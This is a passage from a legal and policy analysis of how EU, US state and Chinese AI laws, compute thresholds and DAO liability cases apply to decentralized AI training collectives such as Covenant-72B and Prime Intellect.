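- In Illinois, hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

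Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that no other state had required such audits.

Prime Intellect's annualized revenue of just over $100 million is about a fifth of the limit. Nvidia has invested in the company, but its revenue would count only if it controlled Prime Intellect. A cloud company also wouldn't become an affiliate just by renting chips to a training run.

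A collective could pass the compute threshold and still count as a small developer because of its low revenue. If contributors donated the roughly $2 billion worth of computing needed to match Grok 4, or accepted newly issued tokens as payment, the group might earn almost nothing. None of the laws defines "gross revenues", so it is unclear whether the term would cover money that a foundation raised by selling its own tokens.

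Treating a group as one person complicates the test further. Suppose New York decided that a coordinator and its contributors were acting in concert, and one contributor was a large cloud company. If the group's revenue included all of its members' revenue, that company alone could push the group above $500 million. A court could instead count only what the group earned from the project. The second reading seems fairer to small contributors, but the law does not specify which reading applies.

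Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an amendment replaced New York's definition based on compute with the one based on revenue. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The earlier definition would have been better suited to a collective with a great deal of hardware and no income.

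California's legislature knowingly left smaller developers out of SB 53. It wrote into the law that their models might one day pose serious catastrophic risks and that the state might then need another law. The state's Department of Technology must also review the law's definitions every year and make its first recommendations by January 1, 2027.

The revenue test also determines which frontier developers can be fined in California and New York. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states, a smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but face no civil penalty under it. Illinois has the same maximum fines as New York, and only its attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level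 Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

### Public services in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to organizations and individuals that offer generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. Offering a model through a programming interface counts. Research and development are exempt if they do not involve a service to the public there.

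A provider is responsible for the content its service generates and must use training data from lawful sources. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. When a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can tell other bodies to take technical measures against it, which in practice could mean blocking it.

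A person in Shanghai who contributes a graphics card to a training run does not offer a service to the public, and a foreign collective that only publishes weights probably does not either. The duties would fall on a company that used those weights in a Chinese chatbot, or on the collective if it ran one itself.

### Building on someone else's model

Decentralized groups often post-train a model they have downloaded. In the EU, a group that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The European Commission expects such a group to document only its own changes and the new training data. If the model has systemic risk, however, the group must meet all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

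Few groups could reach that limit with a leading open model. A third of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training compute is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the total for Covenant-72B. Covenant AI's network would take about five months to do that much post-training. The compute used to make INTELLECT-2 and Hermes 4.3 was probably well below the limits for their starting models, so Prime Intellect and Nous Research probably did not become providers by making them. Alibaba and ByteDance may have duties as providers of the original models, but those duties would not cover changes made by Prime Intellect and Nous Research.

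The limit works less well when many people modify a model in turn, as in Bittensor's Teutonic project, where 203 successful challengers each replaced the previous best model. If the first started with an untrained model and all did the same amount of training, the second would have added 100% to the existing compute, the third 50%, and the fourth exactly a third. None of the last 200 would have exceeded the limit, although together they would have done nearly all the training. Regulators would do better to apply the rule for joint projects and treat Teutonic's coordinator as the provider.

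A group can also become a provider without passing the limit. If the original developer has excluded use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the provider is whoever builds the model into a product and offers it there. A collective that only slightly modified such a model and put it into a chatbot offered in the EU would become responsible for the model as its provider.

The American laws are less clear about modifications. A frontier model's compute includes what was used for the original training and for any later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, a group that makes a small change to a downloaded frontier model becomes the developer of a new one, because the original compute counts toward its total. But under the California and New York laws, it also matters how much compute the person has used or intends to use. This suggests a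 group must do most of the training itself to count as the developer.

Illinois considered clearer wording. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which a senator filed in May, would not have treated the original developer as the developer of a modified version made by an unaffiliated person. It would have treated that person as the developer if they met the definition for the modified version. This would have protected the original company, but not settled whether the company's compute counted against the modifier. The final law contains neither provision.

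### Who would file, report and pay

The table applies the EU and American definitions to the three example runs. The American entries assume a model above the states' compute threshold.

| Run | EU provider | American frontier developer | Who would pay a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-led | The company | The company, with the heaviest duties only if its revenue exceeds $500 million | The company; in California and New York, only above that limit |
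| Foundation-and-token | Whichever of the foundation and the development team publishes the model under its own name | Whoever started the training, perhaps both | The provider in the EU; probably no one in California or New York if revenue is low |
| Leaderless | Possibly the group; no one if its work is not commercial | Whoever started the run; in New York and Illinois, possibly the group | Probably no one, unless the authorities can identify the people involved |

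A leaderless group would have trouble meeting even the basic duties under American law. Someone would have to publish its contact details and decide within 72 hours whether an incident was serious enough to report. The laws don't specify which member of a group must do these things.

In the EU, a leaderless group's license could determine whether anyone the authorities can reach is responsible for its model. If a German company builds a product on the model and the anonymous maintainers have clearly excluded use in the EU, the company becomes the model's provider, and the authorities can reach it. If the maintainers have not excluded EU use, the group may legally remain the provider, while the German company has only the duties that apply to its own product.

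## Counting contributors' computing power together against legal thresholds

A contributor who lends one machine to a large training run supplies only a small share of the run's computing power. The EU and three American states use the total computing power used to train a model to decide whether some of their rules apply. If they counted each contributor separately, a very large run could stay below every threshold. Applying these rules to a collective therefore depends on whose computing power counts toward the total and who has the records to calculate it.

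### Why laws use training compute

Lawmakers want to identify dangerous models early, but tests of what a model can do are expensive, hard to compare and possible only after training. An article from the Institute for Law & AI, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, lists six properties that make training compute a useful substitute:

- It is related to capability. Models trained with more compute generally do more, though some abilities appear abruptly. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP.
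- Developers can't easily reduce it without making the model worse.
- It is a number that regulators can compare across different hardware.
- Developers can estimate it before training starts.
- Outsiders can check it afterward, for example from the chip-hours on a cloud company's bills.
- It is expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies and academics.

The article recommends using a threshold only to trigger closer scrutiny, because compute is an imprecise measure of risk. A small model trained on biological data, for instance, might help someone design a pathogen.

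### The thresholds

Under the first of the EU's two compute thresholds, set out in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is probably general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission considers that amount typical for a one-billion-parameter model with plenty of training data. The threshold is only a guide, so a chess program trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would not be general-purpose, and an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP could be.

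The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The provider can contest the presumption but has to supply the evidence. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact justify it.

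California, New York and Illinois set their threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), a treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues (2025) would be much stricter, banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring smaller runs down to 10²² FLOP.

The United States once had a national threshold too. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ if they trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

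| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it applies | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU | The model probably counts as general-purpose |
| 10²⁵ | EU | The law presumes systemic risk |
| 10²⁶ | California; New York and Illinois from January 2027 | The model counts as a frontier model |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Treaty proposal | Governments allow the training but monitor it |
| Above 10²³ | Treaty proposal | Ban on fine-tuning, a form of post-training |
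| Above 10²⁴ | Treaty proposal | Ban on training |
| 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | United States, 2023 to 2025 | Developers had to report to the government |

### Counting by model, developer or cluster

If 1,000 contributors each carry out 2 × 10²² FLOP of training on the same model, the total is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU counts all the compute used to train a model, so this one passes the systemic-risk threshold even though each contributor's share is far below it.

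A law that counts computing power by developer might not reach the same result. If each person's use were counted separately, each contributor's total would be 2 × 10²² operations. The law would apply only if it attributed all the work to the coordinator or treated the group as one person.

In California and New York, both the model's total computing power and the developer's own actual or intended use must exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. In a leaderless run, the model could therefore pass the threshold without any individual having used enough to count as its developer.

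Some rules apply to computing clusters, which are sets of connected chips, regardless of which model they train. Scher and colleagues would require owners to register every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. A government could use the register to locate the chips, but to add up the compute behind a model, it would also need to know which clusters trained it. Rahman warns that limits on cluster size alone may miss dispersed training runs.

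### What goes into the European total

The European Commission has providers count less compute for ordinary models than for those that may pose systemic risk. For the 10²³ guideline, a provider counts the compute that directly contributed to changing the model's parameters. For the 10²⁵ threshold, it counts nearly all the compute that improved the model's capabilities before release.

| Kind of compute | Included in the total for systemic risk? |
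|---|---|
| Pre-training, and post-training by the provider | Yes |
| Training behind any weights the provider merged, averaged or used as a starting point | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded examples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can obtain | No |
| Tests that do not improve the model | No |
| Failed experiments whose results the developer discarded | No |
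| Training a larger model whose outputs a smaller one learns from | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The rule on averaged weights fits decentralized runs well. In the DiLoCo family of training methods, every accepted update helps change the shared parameters, so the provider must count the computing used to produce it, regardless of who owned the machine. Low-precision operations count the same as any others, because the Commission counts every operation equally.

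Reinforcement learning is a harder case. In INTELLECT-2, the contributors' nodes generated answers, using about 4.5 times as much compute as the cluster that updated the model. If the Commission treated those answers as private synthetic data, the compute used to generate them would count toward the 10²⁵ threshold, making the total for that stage about 5.5 times the cluster's own compute. It might not count toward the 10²³ threshold, since the contributors' nodes did not update the model's parameters.

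If a group starts from downloaded weights, the compute used to train them also counts toward the threshold. A model built on DeepSeek-V3 would start at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the way to 10²⁵. To reach the threshold, the group would need another 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 14 times the compute of Covenant-72B. Whether the group is legally responsible for the new model depends on the separate rule about how much it modified the original.

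### Two methods of estimation

Providers may estimate training compute with any method they believe is accurate to within 30%, as long as they document their assumptions. One of the two methods the Commission describes is based on the model's architecture and multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens (6ND). Repeated text counts each time the model is trained on it. In one of the Commission's examples, a model is trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion.

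The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips rather than parameters, L the time they ran in seconds, H their maximum speed in FLOP per second, and U the share of that speed they achieved. For an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train, the Commission assumes a maximum speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and a utilization of 50%, which gives about 10²³ FLOP. If chips join or leave, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results.

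The American state laws also include later modifications in a model's total, but they prescribe no formula.

### Covenant-72B by architecture

Lidin and colleagues give the exact number of parameters in Covenant-72B as 72,747,327,488. With about 1.1 trillion tokens of pre-training,

C = 6 × 7.27 × 10¹⁰ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

Turning the base model into a chat model meant training on another 14.8 billion tokens, which used 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP and raised the total by 1.3%, to about 4.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

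The run's other published figures allow a check on the number of tokens. Training lasted 6,190 rounds, with 30 steps per round and an average of 16.9 accepted nodes. At each step, a node processed 192 passages of 2,048 tokens:

6,190 × 30 × 16.9 × 192 × 2,048 ≈ 1.23 trillion tokens

This is 12% more than the reported total and would raise the compute to 5.4 × 10²³. The average number of nodes may be slightly off, or some nodes may have completed fewer steps than planned. The difference is well within the Commission's 30% margin.

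### Covenant-72B by hardware

A hardware estimate requires more assumptions. Suppose each accepted node had exactly eight B200 chips, although some contributors supplied more. That gives an average of 135 chips. If they worked for the full 20 minutes allotted to computing in each of the 6,190 rounds, they ran for 7.43 million seconds, or 86 days. A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. With the Commission's example utilization of 50%,

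C = 135 × 7.43 × 10⁶ × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is more than twice the architecture-based figure. The two would agree if utilization were about 21%. The chips may have been idle for part of each round, since nodes that finished early had to wait for the fixed 20 minutes to end.

The architecture-based estimate is more reliable here because the developers know the model's size and roughly how many tokens it was trained on. A hardware estimate would require measuring utilization for dozens of independent contributors. Assuming a single utilization rate for a mix of gaming cards and data-center chips could make the estimate badly wrong.

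### Work that never reached the model

An average of 24.4 nodes submitted updates in each round of Covenant-72B's training, but the validator accepted updates from only 16.9. If the rejected nodes did as much work as the accepted ones, counting them would raise the total training compute by 44%, to 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

In the Commission's view, a developer that generates 100 synthetic examples and keeps the best ten must count the computing power used for all 100, because it needed the full set to make the selection. The same reasoning could apply to contributors whose updates Gauntlet did not select, since it also chose the best updates from a larger group. The argument for leaving these contributors out is that their updates never changed the parameters.

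The comparison is strongest for sound updates that the run rejected only because it accepted at most 20 per round. It is weaker for junk or copied updates, which gave the validator nothing useful to choose from. The guidelines do not address rejected updates. Leaving them out of the compute total seems the better reading for now, since they resemble failed experiments more than training data.

Whether to count failed attempts matters much more in Bittensor's Teutonic contest, where only 203 of 2,163 challenges succeeded. If every attempt used the same compute, including the failures would make the total more than ten times as large.

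Validation is easier to classify because scoring an update resembles the tests that the Commission excludes, although it also helps select better updates. If several validators repeat the same check, the duplicates add nothing to the model. Gauntlet scored only some nodes on small samples, so counting its validation would probably add little to the total.

If a node drops out before uploading its update, its work on that update also has no effect on the model. One node does about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in a full round, so even 1,000 such losses would be about 1% of the total. Repeated calculations probably made a larger difference in Pluralis-8B, where the measured compute was about a fifth higher than the formula gives. If so, the formula's figure is the relevant one in the EU.

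| Method for Covenant-72B | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Architecture, with the reported number of tokens | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Same, plus post-training | 4.9 × 10²³ |
| Architecture, with tokens calculated from the rounds | 5.4 × 10²³ |
| Architecture, with rejected updates included | 6.9 × 10²³ |
| Hardware, at 50% utilization | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |

All five figures are above 10²³ and far below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the choice of method does not affect Covenant-72B's status in the EU. The choice could affect a larger run's status. If accepted updates came to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, adding the same proportion of rejected work would bring the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, over the 10²⁵ threshold.

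### When larger runs might cross the thresholds

Of the decentralized pre-training runs so far, only Covenant-72B and probably Consilience have passed 10²³ FLOP. The treaty proposal has a lower threshold for monitoring, so it would also cover INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B. A run twice the size of Covenant-72B would fall just below the proposal's threshold for a ban.

If compute grows 20-fold a year, the time needed to reach a threshold T is

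t = log(T ÷ 4.8 × 10²³) ÷ log 20

For 10²⁵, this gives log 20.8 ÷ log 20 ≈ 1.01 years. The table starts the calculation from both March 2026, when Covenant-72B was published, and December 2026, because no larger run appeared between those dates.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Multiple of Covenant-72B's compute | 20-fold growth from March 2026 | 20-fold growth from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2.1 | June 2026 | March 2027 |
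| 10²⁵ | 21 | March 2027 | December 2027 |
| 10²⁶ | 208 | December 2027 | September 2028 |

The June 2026 date passed without such a run, so even the later dates may be too early. If decentralized runs grew fivefold a year from December 2026, they would reach 10²⁵ in late 2028 and 10²⁶ in spring 2030. At Covenant-72B's full speed, a run would take four years to reach 10²⁵ and 40 years to reach 10²⁶, so reaching either threshold would require a larger network or much faster nodes.

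### Who has the records

A provider in the EU must estimate its compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the compute to two significant figures and explaining the method. If the estimate doesn't exceed the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring the total in case the run grows.

A coordinator can work out a training run's total compute without knowing who will join. Covenant AI had a target number of tokens, so it could have calculated the planned compute from the start. An open-ended contest like Teutonic has no such target, so its coordinator would have to keep a running total.

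Anyone can count the parameters of a finished model with published weights, but the number of training tokens is harder to verify. A company that leads a run has logs of the work it accepted. For Covenant-72B, the evidence included the validator's scores, the updates in Cloudflare storage and the contributors' records of their hardware. A leaderless run might leave such records scattered among pseudonymous nodes, with nobody responsible for collecting them.

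A public ledger can help regulators count contributors. Lidin and colleagues used the Bittensor blockchain to count at least 70 participants in Covenant-72B, and regulators in any country could consult the same ledger without asking the coordinator or a foreign court for access. But the ledger identifies accounts rather than people, and an account can change hands, so the true number of participants may be higher. It also doesn't contain the updates, which were stored elsewhere.

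A list of participants also doesn't show how many tokens each one processed. A more useful ledger would record every accepted update with the number of steps and tokens used to produce it. A regulator would still need a way to check the nodes' reports. Gauntlet's scores show whether an update improved the model, but not exactly how much computing produced it.

The Institute for Law & AI's article suggests that a few large cloud companies could make verification simpler, because they already bill by the chip-hour. This works less well when the machines belong to many small suppliers and private owners. The article also discusses verification through the chips themselves, which would not depend on a central cloud provider but would require hardware that supports it.

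### Whether compute thresholds still work

Before most of these runs took place, the policy writer Dean Ball argued in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024) that a fixed limit gradually catches smaller developers as computing gets cheaper. If lawmakers raise the limit, they miss models that have become equally capable with less compute. Ball noted that models with 8 billion parameters could match the original GPT-4 on key tests only 18 months after its release. Newer models could also improve their answers by computing for longer after training, which a training total does not include.

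Ball also saw decentralized training as a problem because it could hide the full scale of a run from governments. At the time, it was unclear whether developers could train one model across data centers with different owners, which they have since done. But under a law that counts computing per model, spreading a run over many sites does not lower its total. Ball's concern applies more directly to rules that count computing at each facility, and to cases where evidence of the combined total is hard to find.

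His point about aging thresholds has held up better. France and Germany pressed for a higher EU threshold in 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months, but the Commission had not committed to an update (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The Commission can change the figure without a new vote on the whole Act.

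*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* accepts that thresholds need regular revision. It cites research suggesting that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, capabilities that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take only about 6 × 10²³ three years later, close to the total used to train Covenant-72B. But Covenant-72B performs much like LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained with less than twice as much compute. Decentralized groups do not automatically get the full benefit of better algorithms, so the numerical threshold may understate the risk of some models more than others.

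One alternative is to adjust the threshold for algorithmic progress, much as economists adjust prices for inflation, but researchers have no agreed way to measure that progress. Another is to add a cost test. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models above 10²⁶ FLOP only if the training compute also cost more than $100 million. For a collective using donated machines, such a test would work only if it valued the computing at market prices.

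A collective may cross a compute threshold even if its coordinator has little money, because contributors may bear the cost of the computing. This also complicates the argument that thresholds spare small developers, which assumes that a company able to pay for that much computing can probably afford lawyers and safety staff. At $50 per node-hour, the accepted work on Covenant-72B would have cost about $1.8 million. At the same efficiency, 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $38 million and 10²⁶ FLOP about $385 million.

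The article suggests that open models may warrant lower thresholds for some rules, because other people can train them further and nobody can withdraw them after release. Lower thresholds would bring more decentralized projects within the law, but the cost of compliance could fall on very small teams. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, raised a similar objection on November 30, 2026, to a proposed American safety threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. He argued that rich laboratories could absorb the cost more easily than small firms and independent developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Decentralized projects growing 20-fold a year would reach 10²⁵ FLOP about nine months before they reached 10²⁶.

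## When a group without a company is liable: the DAO cases

A collective that stays below every compute threshold can still face a civil lawsuit. If it never formed a company, the plaintiff first has to work out whom to sue. American courts dealt with that problem between 2022 and 2024 in cases about decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which are groups that hold funds and make decisions through software on a blockchain, often by votes of token holders. None of these cases involved AI, but a collective that uses tokens to fund and govern a training run has much the same structure.

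### Partnerships and associations

Under California law, which the courts applied in the main cases, two or more people who associate "to carry on as coowners a business for profit" form a general partnership by default, even if they never meant to. They don't need a contract or a registration. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Sarcuni et al v. bZx DAO et al* (2023) lists the usual evidence of a partnership: a right to take part in management, a share of profits and losses, and contributions of money, property or services. The right to take part in management is close to essential, while profit sharing is evidence but not a requirement.

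General partners are jointly and severally liable for the partnership's debts, so a claimant can collect the whole amount from any one of them. Suppose five equal partners owe $10 million and only one has money. That partner may have to pay all of it and then try to recover $2 million from each of the others.

An unincorporated association is a looser group, which in California consists of two or more people who join by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose, whether or not for profit. A claimant can sue the association under the name it uses. Members of a nonprofit association do not owe its debts merely because they belong to it, so a claimant can usually collect only from the group's own funds. The choice between the two labels can therefore determine whether a token holder is personally liable.

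### Ooki DAO and the chat box

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran a company, bZeroX, whose software let people make leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices. In August 2021 the company handed the software to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. The DAO's token holders then voted on how to use the administrator keys, which could change the code, suspend trading and move users' funds. On a public call about the transfer, Kistner said that when regulators demanded compliance there would be nothing to do, because "we've given it all to the community".

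The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, sued the DAO in September 2022 for running an unregistered trading platform without checking its customers' identities. Because the DAO had no address or officers, the CFTC sent the complaint through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted it on the discussion forum.

Nobody answered for the DAO, but two advocacy groups and the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz filed briefs objecting to this method of service. They argued, among other things, that a DAO is a technology and that suing it was like suing the internet. Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California replied in *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022) that the CFTC was suing the people who controlled the software through their votes. He included token holders who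 never voted, since he saw no reason to hold the token except to be able to vote.

Orrick also found the forum a sensible place to give notice. The DAO had chosen to communicate there, and its members had discussed the lawsuit and held a straw poll on how to respond. As a precaution, he also had the CFTC deliver the papers to Bean and Kistner, because both still held tokens.

The objectors also cited rulings that street gangs are not unincorporated associations because they have no lawful purpose. Orrick answered that running an exchange is lawful for anyone who follows the rules, and that the federal definition of an association doesn't require a lawful purpose. On that view, a collective that set out to train models for criminals could not escape a federal agency's lawsuit by arguing that its purpose was illegal.

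Ooki DAO never appeared in court. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* suggests that no one came forward to defend it because doing so would have tied them to it. On June 8, 2023, Judge Orrick granted the CFTC a default judgment, which a court can enter when a defendant does not respond. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) takes the regulator's factual allegations as true. It imposes a penalty of $214,514 for each of three violations, $643,542 in total, and orders the website removed. According to a CFTC statement (2023), the order also applies to companies that provide web hosting or domain registration.

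The CFTC called the decision "precedent-setting" in a statement quoted in Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person* (2023). Lawyers who spoke to Blockworks thought a default judgment had limited force as precedent. The lawyers have the better argument on liability, since no defendant contested the facts. The earlier ruling on service is more persuasive because four well-funded opponents argued against it, but it doesn't bind other courts either. Both rulings concerned the DAO and its treasury. Orrick doubted that the CFTC could make individual holders pay.

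### Every token holder a partner

A private lawsuit over the same software went further. On November 5, 2021, a developer working for the DAO opened an emailed Word document that contained malware. The malware gave a hacker the developer's private keys, which the hacker used to take about $55 million of users' cryptocurrency. The DAO approved a compensation plan that, according to the victims, would take thousands of years to repay them. Nineteen users who had lost a total of $1.7 million sued for negligence.

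On March 27, 2023, Judge Larry Burns allowed the case to go ahead. At that stage an American court assumes that the complaint's factual claims are true and decides only whether they plausibly add up to a legal wrong. Burns found that the holders' powers to propose and vote on the DAO's policies, hire people with its money and distribute its treasury among themselves were enough to suggest a general partnership among all of them. The defendants objected that unlimited liability for every holder would be a radical change in the law. Burns disagreed, partly because the founders had chosen not to register the DAO as a company with limited liability.

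Burns kept Kistner in the case, along with two investment firms, Hashed and AGE, although both firms denied ever holding the tokens. He dismissed the claims against two of the founders' companies because the complaint didn't allege that either had held tokens or helped manage the DAO.

The court dismissed Bean from the case for a different reason. The complaint plausibly described him as a partner, but his only alleged link to California was that he had talked business with Kistner, who lived there. A court needs a separate connection to each partner, even if it has one to the partnership. If a training run had members in 20 countries, a Californian court might find that all of them were partners and still have power over only a few.

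The defendants also relied on terms of use that disclaimed liability. Burns held that the terms did not bind users, because the link to them was in small type at the bottom of the home page and users did not have to click to agree. A disclaimer in a model's license might be easier to enforce against someone who downloaded the weights, but it presumably would not bind a stranger who was harmed by the model and had never seen the license.

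### Investors who took part in governance

The third case, against Lido DAO, involved far more money. Lido pools customers' Ether, a cryptocurrency, and uses it as the deposit that lets computers validate transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. According to the complaint, it handled more than $30 billion at a time, employed over 70 people and kept 5% of the rewards for validating transactions. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of its LDO tokens on an exchange in spring 2023 and sold them at a loss that June. He sued the DAO and four investment firms, claiming LDO was a security that Lido should have registered.

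In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), a company called Dolphin CL argued on Lido's behalf that Lido was only software. Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument, writing that votes, a treasury and employees belong to "an entity run by people". He held that the complaint plausibly described a general partnership.

The investors pointed out that a new partner normally needs every existing partner's consent, but anyone can buy LDO. Chhabria replied that partners can change this rule by agreement, even an unspoken one. The founders had designed Lido so that people could join by buying tokens, which suggested such an agreement. Each partner also needed only a right to share in managing the business, not ultimate control of it.

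Who the partners were remained open. Samuels did not argue, as the victims in *Sarcuni* had, that every holder was one. His theory covered only holders with a real ability to influence decisions. Chhabria applied it to each firm:

| Investor | Alleged purchase | Alleged role in governance | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | 100 million LDO, 10% of the total | Guided Lido's development and wrote code | Stays in the case |
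| Andreessen Horowitz | $70 million of LDO | Said it would take part in governance and gave its view on Lido's focus | Stays |
| Dragonfly | $25 million of LDO, then more | Used its votes to approve a further sale to itself | Stays, though a closer call |
| Robot Ventures | Part of a sale of 30 million LDO | None | Dismissed, but Samuels may add it again if evidence emerges |

The ruling of November 18, 2024, alarmed the industry. Qureshi, in *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable For Lido DAO's Actions*, reports that a lawyer at Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm objected that even posting on a forum could now create liability. This overstates the ruling, because the firms that stayed in the case had allegedly bought large stakes as well as taking part in governance, and Chhabria had decided only that the claims were plausible. But he left open the possibility that evidence would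 show a wider partnership, including everyone who had voted or held any LDO.

No court appears to have decided, after hearing evidence, that a token holder owes a DAO's debts. The latest step Law360 lists in *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al* is a January 2025 request by the law firm Susman Godfrey to serve as co-lead counsel for the investors.

Lido DAO, like Ooki DAO, could be notified through its own online forum. Samuels's lawyers posted their *Notice of Motion for Entry of Default Against Lido DAO* (2024) on Lido's governance forum. A training collective that recruits contributors through a public forum or chat server would be just as easy to notify.

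### Developers whose software others misuse

Two other cases deal with people who write open software, and the better known one went in the developers' favor. Uniswap is a set of programs that lets anyone trade almost any token. Buyers who had lost money on scam tokens could not identify the scammers, so in *Risley v. Uniswap Labs* they sued the company that developed the software, its founder and several investors. Judge Katherine Polk Failla, in New York, dismissed the case in August 2023. She compared holding the defendants liable to holding the developer of a self-driving car liable because somebody used the car to rob a bank. In February 2025 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the federal securities claims and sent the state-law claims back to her.

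Chhabria distinguished *Risley* from the Lido case because Samuels had sued the group that issued the token he bought, whereas the buyers in *Risley* had sued the marketplace. A collective whose open model helps a stranger commit fraud looks more like Uniswap than like Lido. The comparison is imperfect because Uniswap's software only let people trade tokens whose contracts the scammers had written themselves, while a collective would have built the model that wrote a scammer's phishing emails.

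In England, *Tulip Trading v. van der Laan* involved the opposite complaint, that developers had failed to act. Tulip, a company connected with the computer scientist Craig Wright, said it had lost the keys to bitcoin worth billions of dollars in a hack. It sued developers of several Bitcoin networks, arguing that they controlled the software and had a legal duty to owners to write a patch that would restore access. The developers replied that they were a shifting group of volunteers with no such control.

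The High Court threw the claim out in 2022. The Court of Appeal revived it in February 2023, holding that Tulip had an arguable case that the developers owed fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty owed by someone entrusted with another's property. The court left for trial the question of how much control the developers had, but the trial never took place. In 2024 another judge found that Wright had not invented Bitcoin, despite his long-standing claim that he had, and Tulip dropped its case.

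| Case | What the court decided | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| *CFTC v. Ooki DAO* | A DAO is an association and broke federal law | Default judgment; no defendant appeared |
| *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* | All token holders may be partners | Claim plausible; no finding of fact |
| *Samuels v. Lido DAO* | Large holders active in governance may be partners | Claim plausible; no finding of fact |
| *Risley v. Uniswap Labs* | Developers not liable under federal securities law for others' scam tokens | Dismissed; upheld on appeal |
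| *Tulip Trading v. van der Laan* | Developers may owe duties to owners | Claim arguable; dropped before trial |

If the claim in *Tulip* had succeeded, the maintainers of a training network might have faced claims for failing to fix or halt it. But the suggested duty depended on the owners having entrusted their property to the developers, and few people harmed by a model will have entrusted anything to the people who trained it.

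### What a legal wrapper protects

A group can avoid accidentally becoming a general partnership by registering as another type of legal entity. Under California law, an association formed under a statute other than the partnership statute, including a foreign one, is generally not a general partnership. This is why many DAOs adopt a legal wrapper, a registered entity that gives the group a recognized legal form.

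| Wrapper | What it protects | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming DAO LLC (since 2021) | Members' personal assets | A public filing, a registered agent in Wyoming and the address of the DAO's smart contract |
| Wyoming decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association (since 2024) | Members' personal assets; the group can own property and sign contracts in its own name | The group's own funds; it needs at least 100 members and must spend any profits on its nonprofit purpose |
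| Marshall Islands DAO LLC (since 2022) | Members' personal assets | A registered agent there, who may need to know the identity of the largest holders |
| Cayman foundation company | The foundation's directors, for debts it takes on; it can exist without any members | The foundation's assets, its directors' conduct and any holders who run a business outside it |
| Swiss foundation | Much the same, with assets dedicated to a fixed purpose | Oversight by a Swiss public authority, and again any holders outside it |

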